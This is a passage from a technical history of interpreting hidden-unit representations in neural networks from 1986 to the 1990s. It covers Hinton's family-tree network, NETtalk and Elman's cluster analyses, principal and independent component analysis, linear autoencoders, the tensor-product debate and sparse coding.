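Hinton tested the network on the four questions he had left out of training. He counted an answer as correct only if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. He trained and tested the network twice, starting from different random weights. One network answered all four questions correctly and the other answered three. The *Nature* paper mentions only a network that "generalizes correctly to the four triples on which it was not trained". Hinton's 1989 review also leaves out the wrong answer.

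Quinlan (1990) points out in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* that a network is extremely unlikely to set all 24 output units correctly by chance. Simple associations between people could not produce the right answers either. In the training data, the person in each test question never occurs with the right answer but does occur with other people, so a method based on direct correlations would favour those other people.

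But seven correct answers out of eight are too few to show precisely how well such networks generalize. Even if the eight tests were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate between about 47 and over 99 per cent. Paccanaro and Hinton gave a less favourable summary in 2000, writing that the 1986 network and a similar one from 1996 typically made one or two errors when four cases were left out of training.

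Good generalization also does not prove that a system has hidden factors like Hinton's. Quinlan gave the same task to FOIL, a program that has no hidden units and searches for explicit logical rules defining each relationship in terms of the others. In 20 trials, each with four randomly chosen test questions, FOIL answered 78 of the 80 correctly.

Hinton also took the results as evidence that the network could use one family to fill gaps in the other. His best evidence is that in every test case, the network slightly activated the right answer's counterpart in the other tree. In *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012) object that his test questions were unsuitable and that he had no control condition to show that the network drew on the other family. It might instead have filled a gap in the English tree from other English facts. Their own experiments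 dealt with both problems and supported Hinton's conclusion more strongly than his had.

The case for the hidden features rests on the drawing of the weights. Hinton named the features himself, and he knew this was a difficulty. He suggested describing a unit by the set of people who turn it on, which avoids "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and training is a search for useful divisions. There are about 8.4 million ways to divide 24 people into two groups, so a unit that separates the English from the Italians is very unlikely to be an accident. The other features are less clear. Hinton interpreted only three of the six person units in his 1986 paper, and in his 1989 review he named unit 4 instead of unit 6 as the one for the branch of the family. This could be a slip, a different network or a new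 reading of the same weights.

Hinton also made the weights easier to interpret by adding weight decay. After every update, the program reduced each weight by 0.2 per cent, so a weight could stay large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. Without decay, the network needed 573 sweeps to reach a negligible error. The published weights come from a 1,500-sweep run with decay, and neither 1986 paper shows the person units without decay.

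Weight decay may help explain why nationality or generation should have its own unit, since the training facts alone do not. Each person has a separate weight to each of the six person units, so those units can have any activations between 0 and 1 for each person. The next layer receives only weighted sums of these activations. The units for nationality and generation could therefore be replaced with two different mixtures of nationality and generation, and the next layer's weights adjusted to undo the mixing. All the answers would stay the same, as they did when the second analyst rotated the factors behind the school tests. Something else, such as weight decay or the path that training takes from small random weights, must favour separate units. But decay can also work against having one unit per feature. Hinton noticed that it sometimes led two units to develop very similar weights, each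 half as large as a single unit would need. This reduces the penalty, which depends on the squares of the weights, because the squares of two weights of w/2 add up to only half of w².

By the four standards of recovery, nationality and generation are decodable from the person units, and each is aligned with a unit in the published network. They are not identifiable from the facts alone, because the mixed units would fit the facts equally well. It is less certain that the network uses them. The network depends on the six person units as a group, since it has no other information about the person in the question, and the size of the weights after decay suggests that each distinction helped to reduce the error. But neither 1986 paper reports a direct test, such as changing the activation of unit 2 and checking whether the answer moves up or down a generation.

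### The comparison with science

Hinton compared the network to a scientist who needs the right terms before stating any law. Chemists have to group substances that look very different as acids, salts or bases before they can express regularities about them. This is much easier for someone who is given the terms in advance. Without them, a scientist can formulate laws using provisional definitions, then use the apparent exceptions to refine those definitions. Hinton saw an analogy with gradient descent, in which errors in the network's answers change both the features and the rules that connect them.

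He also pointed out that the comparison fails in one respect, since scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws" that required heavy computation to work out their predictions.

A deeper problem is what counts as the right generalization. Hinton wanted to say that the 100 training examples implicitly contain the information about how to generalize, and that the network had extracted it correctly. To justify this, he needed a theory of how examples should be used in any subject. "Unfortunately, we know of no such theory," he wrote. He could only show that back-propagation generalized sensibly in particular cases. A mathematical account of why training produces features like these came much later, for simpler networks.

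Shared structure in the data does not guarantee that a network will generalize sensibly. Phillips (1998), in *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans*, discusses a series of small puzzles with the same structure but different symbols. People who have solved three puzzles can predict six of the eight answers in the fourth. A network with shared hidden layers could learn one puzzle but showed no transfer to the next. Many settings of its weights fitted the new puzzle's training examples, but most of those settings gave wrong answers to the remaining examples. This test is harsher than Hinton's because his network saw nearly all the facts about both families during training.

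### The same families in a linear model

Linear relational embedding, the model that Paccanaro and Hinton developed for the family trees, represents each person by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each relationship by a matrix. It has no layers of S-shaped units. To find Colin's aunts, the program multiplies Colin's vector by the "aunt" matrix and finds the people whose vectors are closest to the result. Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices to bring the right answers closer to the result and push the wrong ones away.

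With the original twelve relationships and three numbers per person, the model completed every fact correctly when 12 of the 112 were missing from its training data. It could even name Colin's aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, when both facts about them were missing, which required learning the meaning of "aunt" and all three people's places in the tree from the remaining facts. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton then improved the training method, and the model could generally complete all 112 facts with 28 left out.

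They also argued that a system should be tested on questions that have no answer, not only on missing facts that are true. The 24 people and 12 relationships can form 288 questions, and 184 of them, such as who Christopher's father is, have no answer. A system that has learned the structure of the tree should recognize these. Hinton did not test this in 1986. The new model had a "don't know" response and almost always gave it with full confidence when a question had no answer.

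This model also learned features that people can name. In one solution, the third number in each person's vector was almost a code for nationality. In a larger test on 49 members of a real family, one number encoded the generation in an unexpected way. It was negative for the first, third and fifth generations and positive for the second and fourth, and within each of these groups it became smaller with each generation.

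However, the training objective depends only on the distances between vectors, so it does not favour a separate number for nationality. This is the same rotation problem that arises in factor analysis. Paccanaro and Hinton found that different starting points led to different solutions, which almost always generalized equally well.

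## Reading hidden layers with cluster and factor analysis, 1986 to 1992

Weight diagrams like Hinton's are rarely readable in larger networks, where a hidden unit combines many inputs and often serves several functions. Researchers therefore turned to statistical methods, including factor analysis, with hidden units as the variables instead of school tests.

### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to convert English spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The network receives seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units represent features of articulation, such as where in the mouth the speaker makes the sound, and the other five mark stress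 and syllable boundaries. After training by back-propagation on the 1,000 most common English words, the network produced the right phoneme 95 per cent of the time. Without hidden units, performance levelled off at 82 per cent.

A typical input strongly activated about 16 of the 80 hidden units, or 20 per cent. A few units had an obvious meaning, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared patterns of activity across the whole hidden layer. For each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as the letter "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the hidden patterns over all its occurrences in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each, which they grouped by hierarchical clustering.

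The method starts with every vector in its own cluster, joins the two closest clusters, and repeats this until only one is left. Suppose the vectors for four patterns in a two-unit layer are A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.2), C = (0.1, 0.9) and D = (0.2, 0.6). A and B join first because they are only 0.14 apart, followed by C and D, which are 0.32 apart. In the version that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their two farthest members, so the two pairs join at 1.13, the distance from A to C. The joins form a tree, with similar patterns on neighbouring branches.

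The main division in NETtalk's tree completely separated vowels from consonants. The branches within the vowels mostly followed the letter, while those within the consonants depended more on similarity of sound.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and no one could match a unit in one network with a unit that did the same job in another. Yet the three trees were the same except in some details. They concluded that anyone looking for what such networks have in common should study groups of units rather than single units or connections.

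Two networks can produce the same tree even when their units differ, partly because clustering uses only the distances between patterns. Rotating the axes, as the second analyst of the school tests did, does not change these distances, so networks that held the same arrangement of patterns at different angles would have identical trees. For the same reason, a tree cannot show whether a factor is aligned. The vowels would form the same cluster whether one unit or all 80 distinguished them from consonants.

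The split between vowels and consonants is also less of a discovery than the family-tree network's encoding of generation, because the desired outputs already contained the split. Vowels had a height feature and a stress level, while consonants had features such as "stop" or "nasal" and a different set of stress marks. The network had to distinguish the two classes somewhere to produce these outputs.

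Rosenberg's later analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, avoids this problem because it examines a version of the network whose phoneme code had no articulatory features. The main division was again between vowels and consonants. Factor analysis of the hidden activations also suggested two factors behind the vowels, tongue height and place of articulation. The network's mistakes supported this reading, since it tended to confuse vowels that were similar in these two respects.

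The result prompted a closer look at English spelling, which showed that the simple correspondences between vowel sounds and letters largely capture place of articulation and, to some extent, height. The network was given no information about the position of the mouth, but its hidden layer preserved what the spelling reflected of it. A table of letters and sounds would have shown much the same pattern, though apparently no one had looked for it there.

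### Elman's word-prediction network

NETtalk cannot use anything outside its seven-letter window. Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) removed this limit with a simple recurrent network. After each word, the program copies the hidden pattern into context units, which feed it back to the hidden units along with the next word. The hidden pattern can therefore carry information from any earlier point.

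Elman's program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and ran them together into a stream of more than 27,000 words. A network with 150 hidden units learned to predict the next word in the stream. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary had its own input unit, so the input code did not make "cat" more similar to "mouse" than to "break". After six passes through the stream, the network's outputs were close to the true probabilities of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.916 (1 would be a perfect match in proportions).

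Elman averaged the hidden patterns for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree, which first separated verbs from nouns. The verbs fell into groups according to whether they required, allowed or excluded a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included separate groups for breakable things and food.

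Elman supplied names such as "animate". The network received only sequences of words, so it could group the large animals only by where their names occur, for example before "smash" and "eat". Elman acknowledged that the network had no information connecting these classes to the world, and he repeated James McClelland's comparison with trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

He then tested the trained network on an invented word, "zog", whose input code the network had never received. He replaced "man" with "zog" in a new set of 10,000 sentences and ran them through the network without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" had the same relationship to the other words as "man" had before.

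### Plate's warning

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such a tree even without learning. A hidden pattern depends on the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words.

In a simplified network, the hidden pattern is the sum of two parts, a for the current word and b for the context. The average pattern for "cookie" is then a("cookie") plus the average b of the contexts in which "cookie" occurs. With random weights and many hidden units, the a parts of any two words are about equally far apart, so they don't bring any particular words together. But "cookie" and "bread" both follow "eat", so their average b parts are nearly the same, and the two words end up close together. Averaging thus produces clusters that reflect a real regularity in the sentences, even though the network has learned nothing.

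The zog experiment doesn't settle the matter, because "zog" is close to the case Plate described. If "zog" used one of the network's two spare input units, back-propagation had left the weights from that unit at their random starting values, because the unit had never been on. The position of "zog" in the tree must then have come from the words before it. Training had shaped the weights that carried this context, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of those weights from the effect of averaging.

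Plate recommended clustering each occurrence of a word individually and checking that it was closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words. Elman did this for the whole stream. No occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch, and the upper part of the tree was the same as before. Occurrences of "boy" at the beginning of a sentence mostly formed one group and those at the end another, and the same was true of "girl".

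This shows that averaging had not hidden a jumble of overlapping patterns. It does not establish that training created the tree, because Elman did not report the same test on an untrained network. NETtalk's 79 vectors were also averages, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported neither check.

### Networks trained on known grammars

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), at Carnegie Mellon University, made the missing comparison for a smaller problem. In *Graded State Machines*, they trained Elman's type of network on letter strings from a finite-state grammar, which is a set of numbered nodes joined by arrows labelled with letters. Following the arrows from the start node to the end node produces a string such as TXXVV. The current node is a hidden factor because it determines which letters can come next but never appears in the string. It is also known exactly, unlike the categories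 of English words.

Each of the five letters labels two arrows, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one. In TXXVV, for example, the first X can be followed by S or X, and the second by T or V. A network with three hidden units learned the grammar from 60,000 strings. It then accepted all 20,000 new grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted only the 260 grammatical ones.

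The hidden patterns of this network formed one cluster for each node, whichever letter had led there. A network with 15 hidden units also performed perfectly, but only two nodes had a single cluster each. The others had several, depending on which arrow the string had followed to reach the node. Someone who knows the grammar can still assign every cluster to its node. To anyone else, the clusters would suggest a grammar with more states than the real one, and the network's behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

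Too few units can cause the opposite problem. The same two letters can follow nodes 1 and 3. Some of the three-unit networks developed almost identical patterns for these nodes, so they could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an earlier paper by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, follows the clusters through training on a reduced grammar with 12 strings. Before training, the hidden patterns already formed a cluster for each letter, subdivided by the preceding letters. The untrained network would therefore have passed the test that Plate proposed and Elman applied. The distances between the patterns were small, but a clustering program would still draw a neat tree.

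After 100 training passes through the strings, letters with similar successors had moved into the same groups, and the traces of earlier letters had almost disappeared. By about 700 passes, the network clearly separated the first and second occurrences of the same letter. Later still, it learned to make predictions that depended on the whole path.

In this network, training added only the grouping by prediction. In Elman's sentences, words of the same category share both their typical predecessors and their typical successors, so his tree alone cannot show which of these similarities produced the grouping. The accuracy of his network's predictions is better evidence that it had learned the categories, because it could not have reached that accuracy by memorizing 29 unrelated words. Comparing trained networks with randomly initialized ones became a standard check only much later, for example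 in work on sparse autoencoders.

If the hidden patterns behave like the nodes of a grammar, one can try to write the grammar down. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) used networks in which each weight applies to the product of a state unit and an input unit. To extract a grammar from such a network, a program divides each state unit's range into a few intervals and treats each combination of intervals as one state. It then records which letters lead from one state to another and merges states that have the same consequences. Merging removes duplicates like those that appeared with 15 hidden units.

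In a companion paper, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted grammars they had not known in advance, both during and after training. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also extracted an automaton, the machine that corresponds to such a grammar, from a trained network. An extracted automaton is more explicit than a cluster tree because anyone can run it on new strings and compare its output with the network's. However, different choices of interval can yield different automata from the same network, all consistent with the training strings.

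A network's states may also be less stable than an automaton's. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the failure of some trained networks on long strings to drift in their internal states. An automaton that describes such a network correctly on short strings then misdescribes it on long ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes extracting automata as one forerunner of current attempts to trace the mechanisms of large language models.

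### Principal component analysis

A cluster tree shows which patterns are similar, but not in what respect they are similar or in what order a network passes through them. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, needed to know both to find out how a network keeps track of grammar over a long sentence.

The sentences now contained relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The network had to predict a plural verb after "chases" because the subject is "boys", even though the most recent noun, "Mary", is singular. It could not learn the task when all the complex sentences were included from the start. It succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75 per cent.

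The hidden layer had 70 units, and Elman did not expect any single unit to stand for a grammatical property. He used principal component analysis, which replaces the units with a new set of axes. The first axis, or component, is the direction in which the hidden patterns vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If S is the table of covariances between units, the components are the vectors v for which

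Sv = λv

where λ (lambda) is the variance of the patterns along v.

The second component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two sentences had different values on this component from the first word through the identical relative clause, then converged at the main verb, after which the information was no longer needed. The first and third components together distinguished subjects from objects and the three types of verb. On the first and eleventh, a relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause but in a shifted position, and a clause nested inside it was shifted further. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels of nesting, as did the network's predictions for sentences in which the outer verb comes after the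 inner clauses.

Principal components have a unique rotation whenever the variances along them differ, but those variances may have little to do with the factors. Suppose one hidden unit tracks verbal ability and another numerical ability, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The first component is then 0.71 times their sum, with a variance of 1.6, and the second is 0.71 times their difference, with a variance of 0.4. The components therefore measure general ability and numerical ability relative to verbal ability, even though each original ability has its own unit.

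Elman's components satisfy one condition for alignment, because the method that produced them did not use grammatical labels. But he used his knowledge of grammar to choose which of the 70 components to display, and he showed their behaviour on a handful of sentences. These examples are good evidence that subject number is decodable, but weaker evidence that the second component represents only subject number.

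A direction can also have a large variance without mattering to the output. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* applied the usual methods to a network similar to NETtalk, with 300 hidden units and perfect performance on 2,998 one-syllable words. Clustering followed the spelling rule and placed "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network had also learned the exceptions and pronounced all four words correctly. The first three principal components accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance and misplaced many of the same words.

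Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates labeled groups. With 160 examples, it perfectly separated words with a long "i" from words with a short "i". It did just as well when he assigned the words to the groups at random, because in 300 dimensions a single direction can separate 160 points into almost any two groups. Probes, which also learn from labels, later had the same problem.

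### Contribution analysis

What these methods leave out is the set of weights that lead from the hidden units to the output. A unit may vary a great deal and have almost no influence, or vary little and have a lot. Dennis Sanger's contribution analysis of 1989 takes this into account. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe it, the contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit for a given input is

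c = w × a × s

where w is the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit, a is the hidden unit's activation, and s is +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. A unit with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to an output that should be on. A unit with an activation of only 0.3 but a weight of 3 contributes 0.9. If the output should be off, both contributions become negative, because both units push it the wrong way.

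If a hidden unit connects directly to the output, the size of its contribution is the amount by which the output unit's total input would change if someone switched off only that hidden unit. The method therefore predicts the effect of small damage to the network, which neither clustering nor principal component analysis can do from activations alone.

Each combination of input, hidden unit and output unit has one contribution, so the contributions form a three-way table. Sanger applied principal component analysis to slices of this table from a small version of NETtalk. A slice for one output unit shows which hidden units work together to produce that unit's output, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

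Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units one at a time during training. These networks also have direct connections from input to output, so the hidden units perform only part of the computation. To make the components easier to interpret, they applied varimax, the rotation that psychologists use for test scores. They trained three networks on each of several problems. In one problem, the network had to compare the sum or product of two numbers with a third number. The networks differed in their number of hidden units and in their components, but all separated the answers "greater", "less" and "equal". Those that learned both operations also distinguished adding from multiplying. As with NETtalk, different networks made the same distinctions using different hidden units.

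The factor s can itself create patterns. In another problem, the network had to decide which of two interlocking spirals a point belonged to. Each point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other, and the analysis treated the two points alike. Shultz and Elman took this as a sign that the networks used the symmetry. But for a direct connection from an input unit, the contribution w × a × s is the same for both points whatever the network has learned, because the activation and the desired output both change sign. The hidden units' contributions do not have to match in this way, so the network may have learned some of the symmetry. Shultz and Elman themselves suspected that s was making the results harder to interpret, and noted that a network does not have the right answer while it is processing an input.

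Bullinaria instead projected the hidden patterns onto the output weights, which are the directions the network uses to choose a sound. "Give" and "pint" now appeared on the correct side, but close to the border. He then damaged the network by shrinking all its weights. The words nearest the border tended to fail first, and most of the errors were on uncommon exceptions, which the damaged network pronounced according to the rule. The projections predicted how the output would change, so this tested whether the network used the directions they measured. The test was possible because the network had a single hidden layer and one output unit for each sound in each position. In a deeper network, the output weights do not show what the earlier layers contribute.

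### Do hidden patterns have working parts?

In *What connectionist models learn* (1990), Stephen Hanson and David Burr argued that the distinctive value of neural networks was that they let researchers study how learning and representation interact, and supported this with analyses of several large networks. The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints other researchers' comments alongside its main articles, when researchers disagreed about how networks related to symbol processing.

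Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had started much of that dispute in 1988. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system of symbols explains this because its rules operate on the parts of a thought, and both thoughts consist of the same parts in different places. A network that represented the thoughts only by activating units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" would activate the same units for both. In a passage that Elman quotes, they say that a system needs "two degrees of freedom", one for which concepts are active and the other for how they combine. One could train a network to represent the first thought and not the second, so in their view networks do not explain why human thought is systematic. They argued that a network that did contain structured symbols would only be a new way to build a symbol system.

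Paul Smolensky, who developed harmony theory, replied that a distributed pattern can have parts. In his first example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, with features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. He then proposed a general method, the tensor product, which multiplies each number in the pattern for a thing by each number in the pattern for its role.

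Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.71, 0.71) and the role of loved one (0.71, −0.71). John as lover is then (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and Mary as loved one is (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71). Their sum, (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71), represents "John loves Mary". "Mary loves John" is (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71). Adding John and Mary without roles would give (1, 1) for both thoughts. A later unit can test whether John is the lover by multiplying each of the first two numbers by 0.71 and adding the results, which gives 1 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John".

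Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these parts cannot cause anything. Writing the sentence "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but a network can hold the four numbers above without holding the pattern for John as lover. Only the four activations are physically present, and the same four numbers are the sum of countless other pairs of patterns. Smolensky came to accept that the processing runs on the activations, but maintained that the parts still explain what the processing achieves.

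Elman took a similar view of his own network. He compared it to a combination lock, which each number moves into a new state. The open lock no longer contains the numbers, but it opened only because they were entered in the right order. He used the philosopher Tim van Gelder's term for this, "functionally compositional". In response to doubts that networks can represent structure, he pointed to the regular displacement of his relative clauses and to the network's correct predictions for sentences that were new to it.

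The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If a part must be physically present to be a cause, Smolensky's parts don't qualify, whatever the network does. By the standard of use, a part counts as a cause if altering it changes the output in the right way. Adding the difference between the patterns for "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" to another pattern can do this, even though no unit is reserved for the lover. One could test this in Elman's network by shifting the hidden pattern along the second component after "boy who boys chase" and checking whether the network then predicted "chase" instead of "chases". Elman recorded the component but did not report changing it.

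## What unsupervised networks can and cannot identify, 1987 to 1999

Three NETtalk networks that started from different random weights ended up with nearly the same cluster tree but completely different hidden units. Researchers soon proved why such differences arise in simpler networks that learn without labels. Without labels, only the data, the assumptions built into the training and the random starting weights can determine what a hidden unit represents. Researchers also found assumptions that give each hidden unit a fixed meaning, at least when the factors combine linearly.

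### Compressing a photograph

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input through a hidden layer too narrow to copy it. *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images* (Cottrell, Munro and Zipser, 1987) used one to compress a photograph of a research group in San Diego. The network processed patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with 64 input units, 16 hidden units and 64 output units. It learned by back-propagation from 150,000 randomly chosen patches and then reproduced the whole picture patch by patch.

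With each hidden activation rounded to one of 16 values, the picture used one bit per pixel instead of eight, and the squared error was 0.68 per cent of the squared intensity. Rounding to 32 values reduced the error to 0.47 per cent, but the stripes on one man's shirt were still missing. They appeared only when the network had 32 hidden units.

Cottrell and colleagues compared their network with principal component analysis, a good method that engineers already had for this job. The variances of principal components usually fall off quickly and can differ by orders of magnitude, whereas the network's hidden units all had about the same variance and no obvious order. Cottrell and colleagues conjectured that the units covered the same space as the first several principal components, but along rotated axes. The units mostly stayed in the nearly straight part of their S-shaped curve, and a purely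 linear network gave compatible results.

### What a linear autoencoder learns

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out the linear case completely. Let x be the input, A the table of weights into the hidden layer and B the table of weights out of it. The hidden activations and the output are then

h = Ax

x̂ = Bh = BAx

With p hidden units, the squared error is smallest when BA projects the input onto the principal subspace, the space spanned by the first p principal components. The error on a new input is then its squared distance from that subspace.

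Training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, because there are none. The projection onto any other set of p components is a saddle point, where some change in the weights still reduces the error. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 components out of 64, and only one of them gives a minimum. Baldi and Hornik believed that the main features of this result also held for linear networks with several hidden layers. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved a 1989 conjecture that such networks have no poor local minima at any depth.

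But only the product BA is unique. Take any invertible table C with p rows and columns, and replace A by CA and B by BC⁻¹. The output is then

(BC⁻¹)(CA)x = BAx

which is the same as before for every input. The hidden activations, however, have changed from h to Ch.

This allows even more freedom than the rotation problem in factor analysis. Suppose two hidden units carry verbal ability V and numerical ability N. The training error would be the same if they carried V and V + 0.1N, because the output weights could recover N by subtracting the first activation from the second and multiplying the difference by ten. Both units would then look like units for verbal ability, even though the second also carries N.

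Any factor that is a weighted sum of the inputs and lies within the principal subspace can therefore be decoded from the hidden layer for any C, but C alone determines whether a unit is aligned with that factor. Baldi and Hornik expected the C that back-propagation finds to look fairly random. They thought this explained why the hidden units contributed so evenly and why earlier researchers had missed the connection with principal components.

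Bischof and Hornik point out that nonlinear hidden units do not help a network with one hidden layer if its output units are linear.

One way to remove the freedom is to require the hidden units' incoming weight vectors to have unit length and be at right angles to each other, and their activations to be uncorrelated. Each unit then represents one principal component, which may still be a mixture of factors. Saund (1987), in *Dimensionality-Reduction Using Connectionist Networks*, took the more direct approach of adding a pressure during training that pushed the hidden units towards a code he had chosen in advance for a continuous variable.

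Weight decay, which Hinton used in the family-tree network, only partly solves the problem in a linear network. It rules out lopsided pairs such as V and V + 0.1N because they need large output weights. But rotating the hidden units does not change the sum of the squared weights, so decay cannot favour V and N over their sum and difference. The family-tree network's S-shaped units do not have this exact symmetry.

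### Independent component analysis

Principal components depend only on covariances, whereas independent component analysis (ICA) uses the rest of the data's distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) introduce ICA in *Independent Component Analysis* with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights.

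For a case simple enough to work out by hand, suppose that two sources s₁ and s₂ each switch at random between +1 and −1, independently of each other. The recordings are

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂

x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

Each recording has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. These three numbers cannot determine the four weights in the mixture.

The first step is to remove the correlation. The sum of the recordings is 3(s₁ + s₂) and their difference is s₁ − s₂. Scaling both to a variance of 1 gives

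u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The correlation between u and v is zero, so principal component analysis cannot separate the sources any further, although u and v each still mix both sources. But u and v are not independent. If u is 1.41 or −1.41, the sources are equal and v must be 0. If u is 0, v must be 1.41 or −1.41.

An analyst can find the remaining rotation by trying different angles. Every weighted sum cos φ · s₁ + sin φ · s₂ has a variance of 1, but its average fourth power is 1 + sin²(2φ). That is 2 for u and v, where φ is 45 or −45 degrees, and 1 when φ is 0 or 90 degrees and the sum is one of the sources. A Gaussian signal with the same variance has an average fourth power of 3. Turning the axes until the average fourth power is as far from 3 as possible therefore recovers the sources, (u + v)/√2 = s₁ and (u − v)/√2 = s₂.

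If the sources had been Gaussian, the average fourth power would have been 3 at every angle, and the rotation problem would have remained. The method works for other distributions because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations are the unmixed sources.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. With two sources it comes down to one equation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the two densities. If two rotated mixtures are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one function of each mixture, so its derivative with respect to both must be zero. For a rotation by φ this requires

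sin φ cos φ [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)] = 0

for all values of s₁ and s₂. Either φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the sources or changes their signs, or the bracket is always zero. The bracket contains one term that depends only on s₁ and another that depends only on s₂, so it can be zero everywhere only if both second derivatives are the same constant. The logarithm of each density is then a quadratic function, which makes both sources Gaussian. One Gaussian source among the others does no harm.

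Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich had proved the underlying theorem in the 1950s, and Pierre Comon made it the basis of ICA in 1994. The following year Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published a neural network version. Their network passes weighted sums of the recordings through S-shaped curves, so every output lies between 0 and 1, and training maximizes the joint entropy of the outputs. Entropy is greatest when the outputs are spread evenly over all combinations of values, so that no output carries any information about another. The network separated mixtures of up to ten speakers. The curve has to suit the sources. An S-shaped curve works for speech, which is mostly quiet with occasional large values, but the two-valued signals in the example would need a different curve.

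In these networks, units no longer align with sources only by chance. Hyvarinen and Oja's *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis* introduced simple learning rules under which each unit learns to extract one source. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain undetermined, which the usual definition of identifiability allows.

Basic ICA is restrictive because it assumes that the sources are independent, that there are as many recordings as sources, that the mixing is linear and that there is no noise. Properties other than non-Gaussianity can also make a linear mixture identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe methods for signals that are correlated over time or whose variance changes, and for data that cannot be negative.

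### Sparse coding

In *Nature* in 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field described a method that allows for noise and does not need a particular number of factors. They treated an image patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ with activations aᵢ, and minimized

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term adds up the squared errors over the pixels. The second penalizes activity, for example with S(a) = |a|, and λ sets its weight. Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program finds the activations that minimize E with the current patterns, then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It also has to limit the size of the patterns. Otherwise it could double every pattern and halve every activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the picture.

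In sparse coding, a unit's activation depends on which other patterns are available to represent the image. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The image (1, 1) is the sum of the first two patterns, with a penalty of 2, or 1.41 times the third, with a penalty of 1.41, so the sparse code uses only the third. For the image (1, 0), the sparse code uses only the first pattern, and the third unit is off. If the third unit instead computed a weighted sum of the pixels using its own pattern, its activation would be 0.71.

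The penalty also removes a linear autoencoder's freedom to rotate its axes. Rotating a patch's activations from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) leaves the sum of their squares at 1 but raises the sum of their absolute values from 1 to 1.41. Training therefore favours axes on which most activations are zero. The penalty corresponds to assuming that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, with distributions that have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider noise and the larger number of factors the only real differences between this kind of model and ICA.

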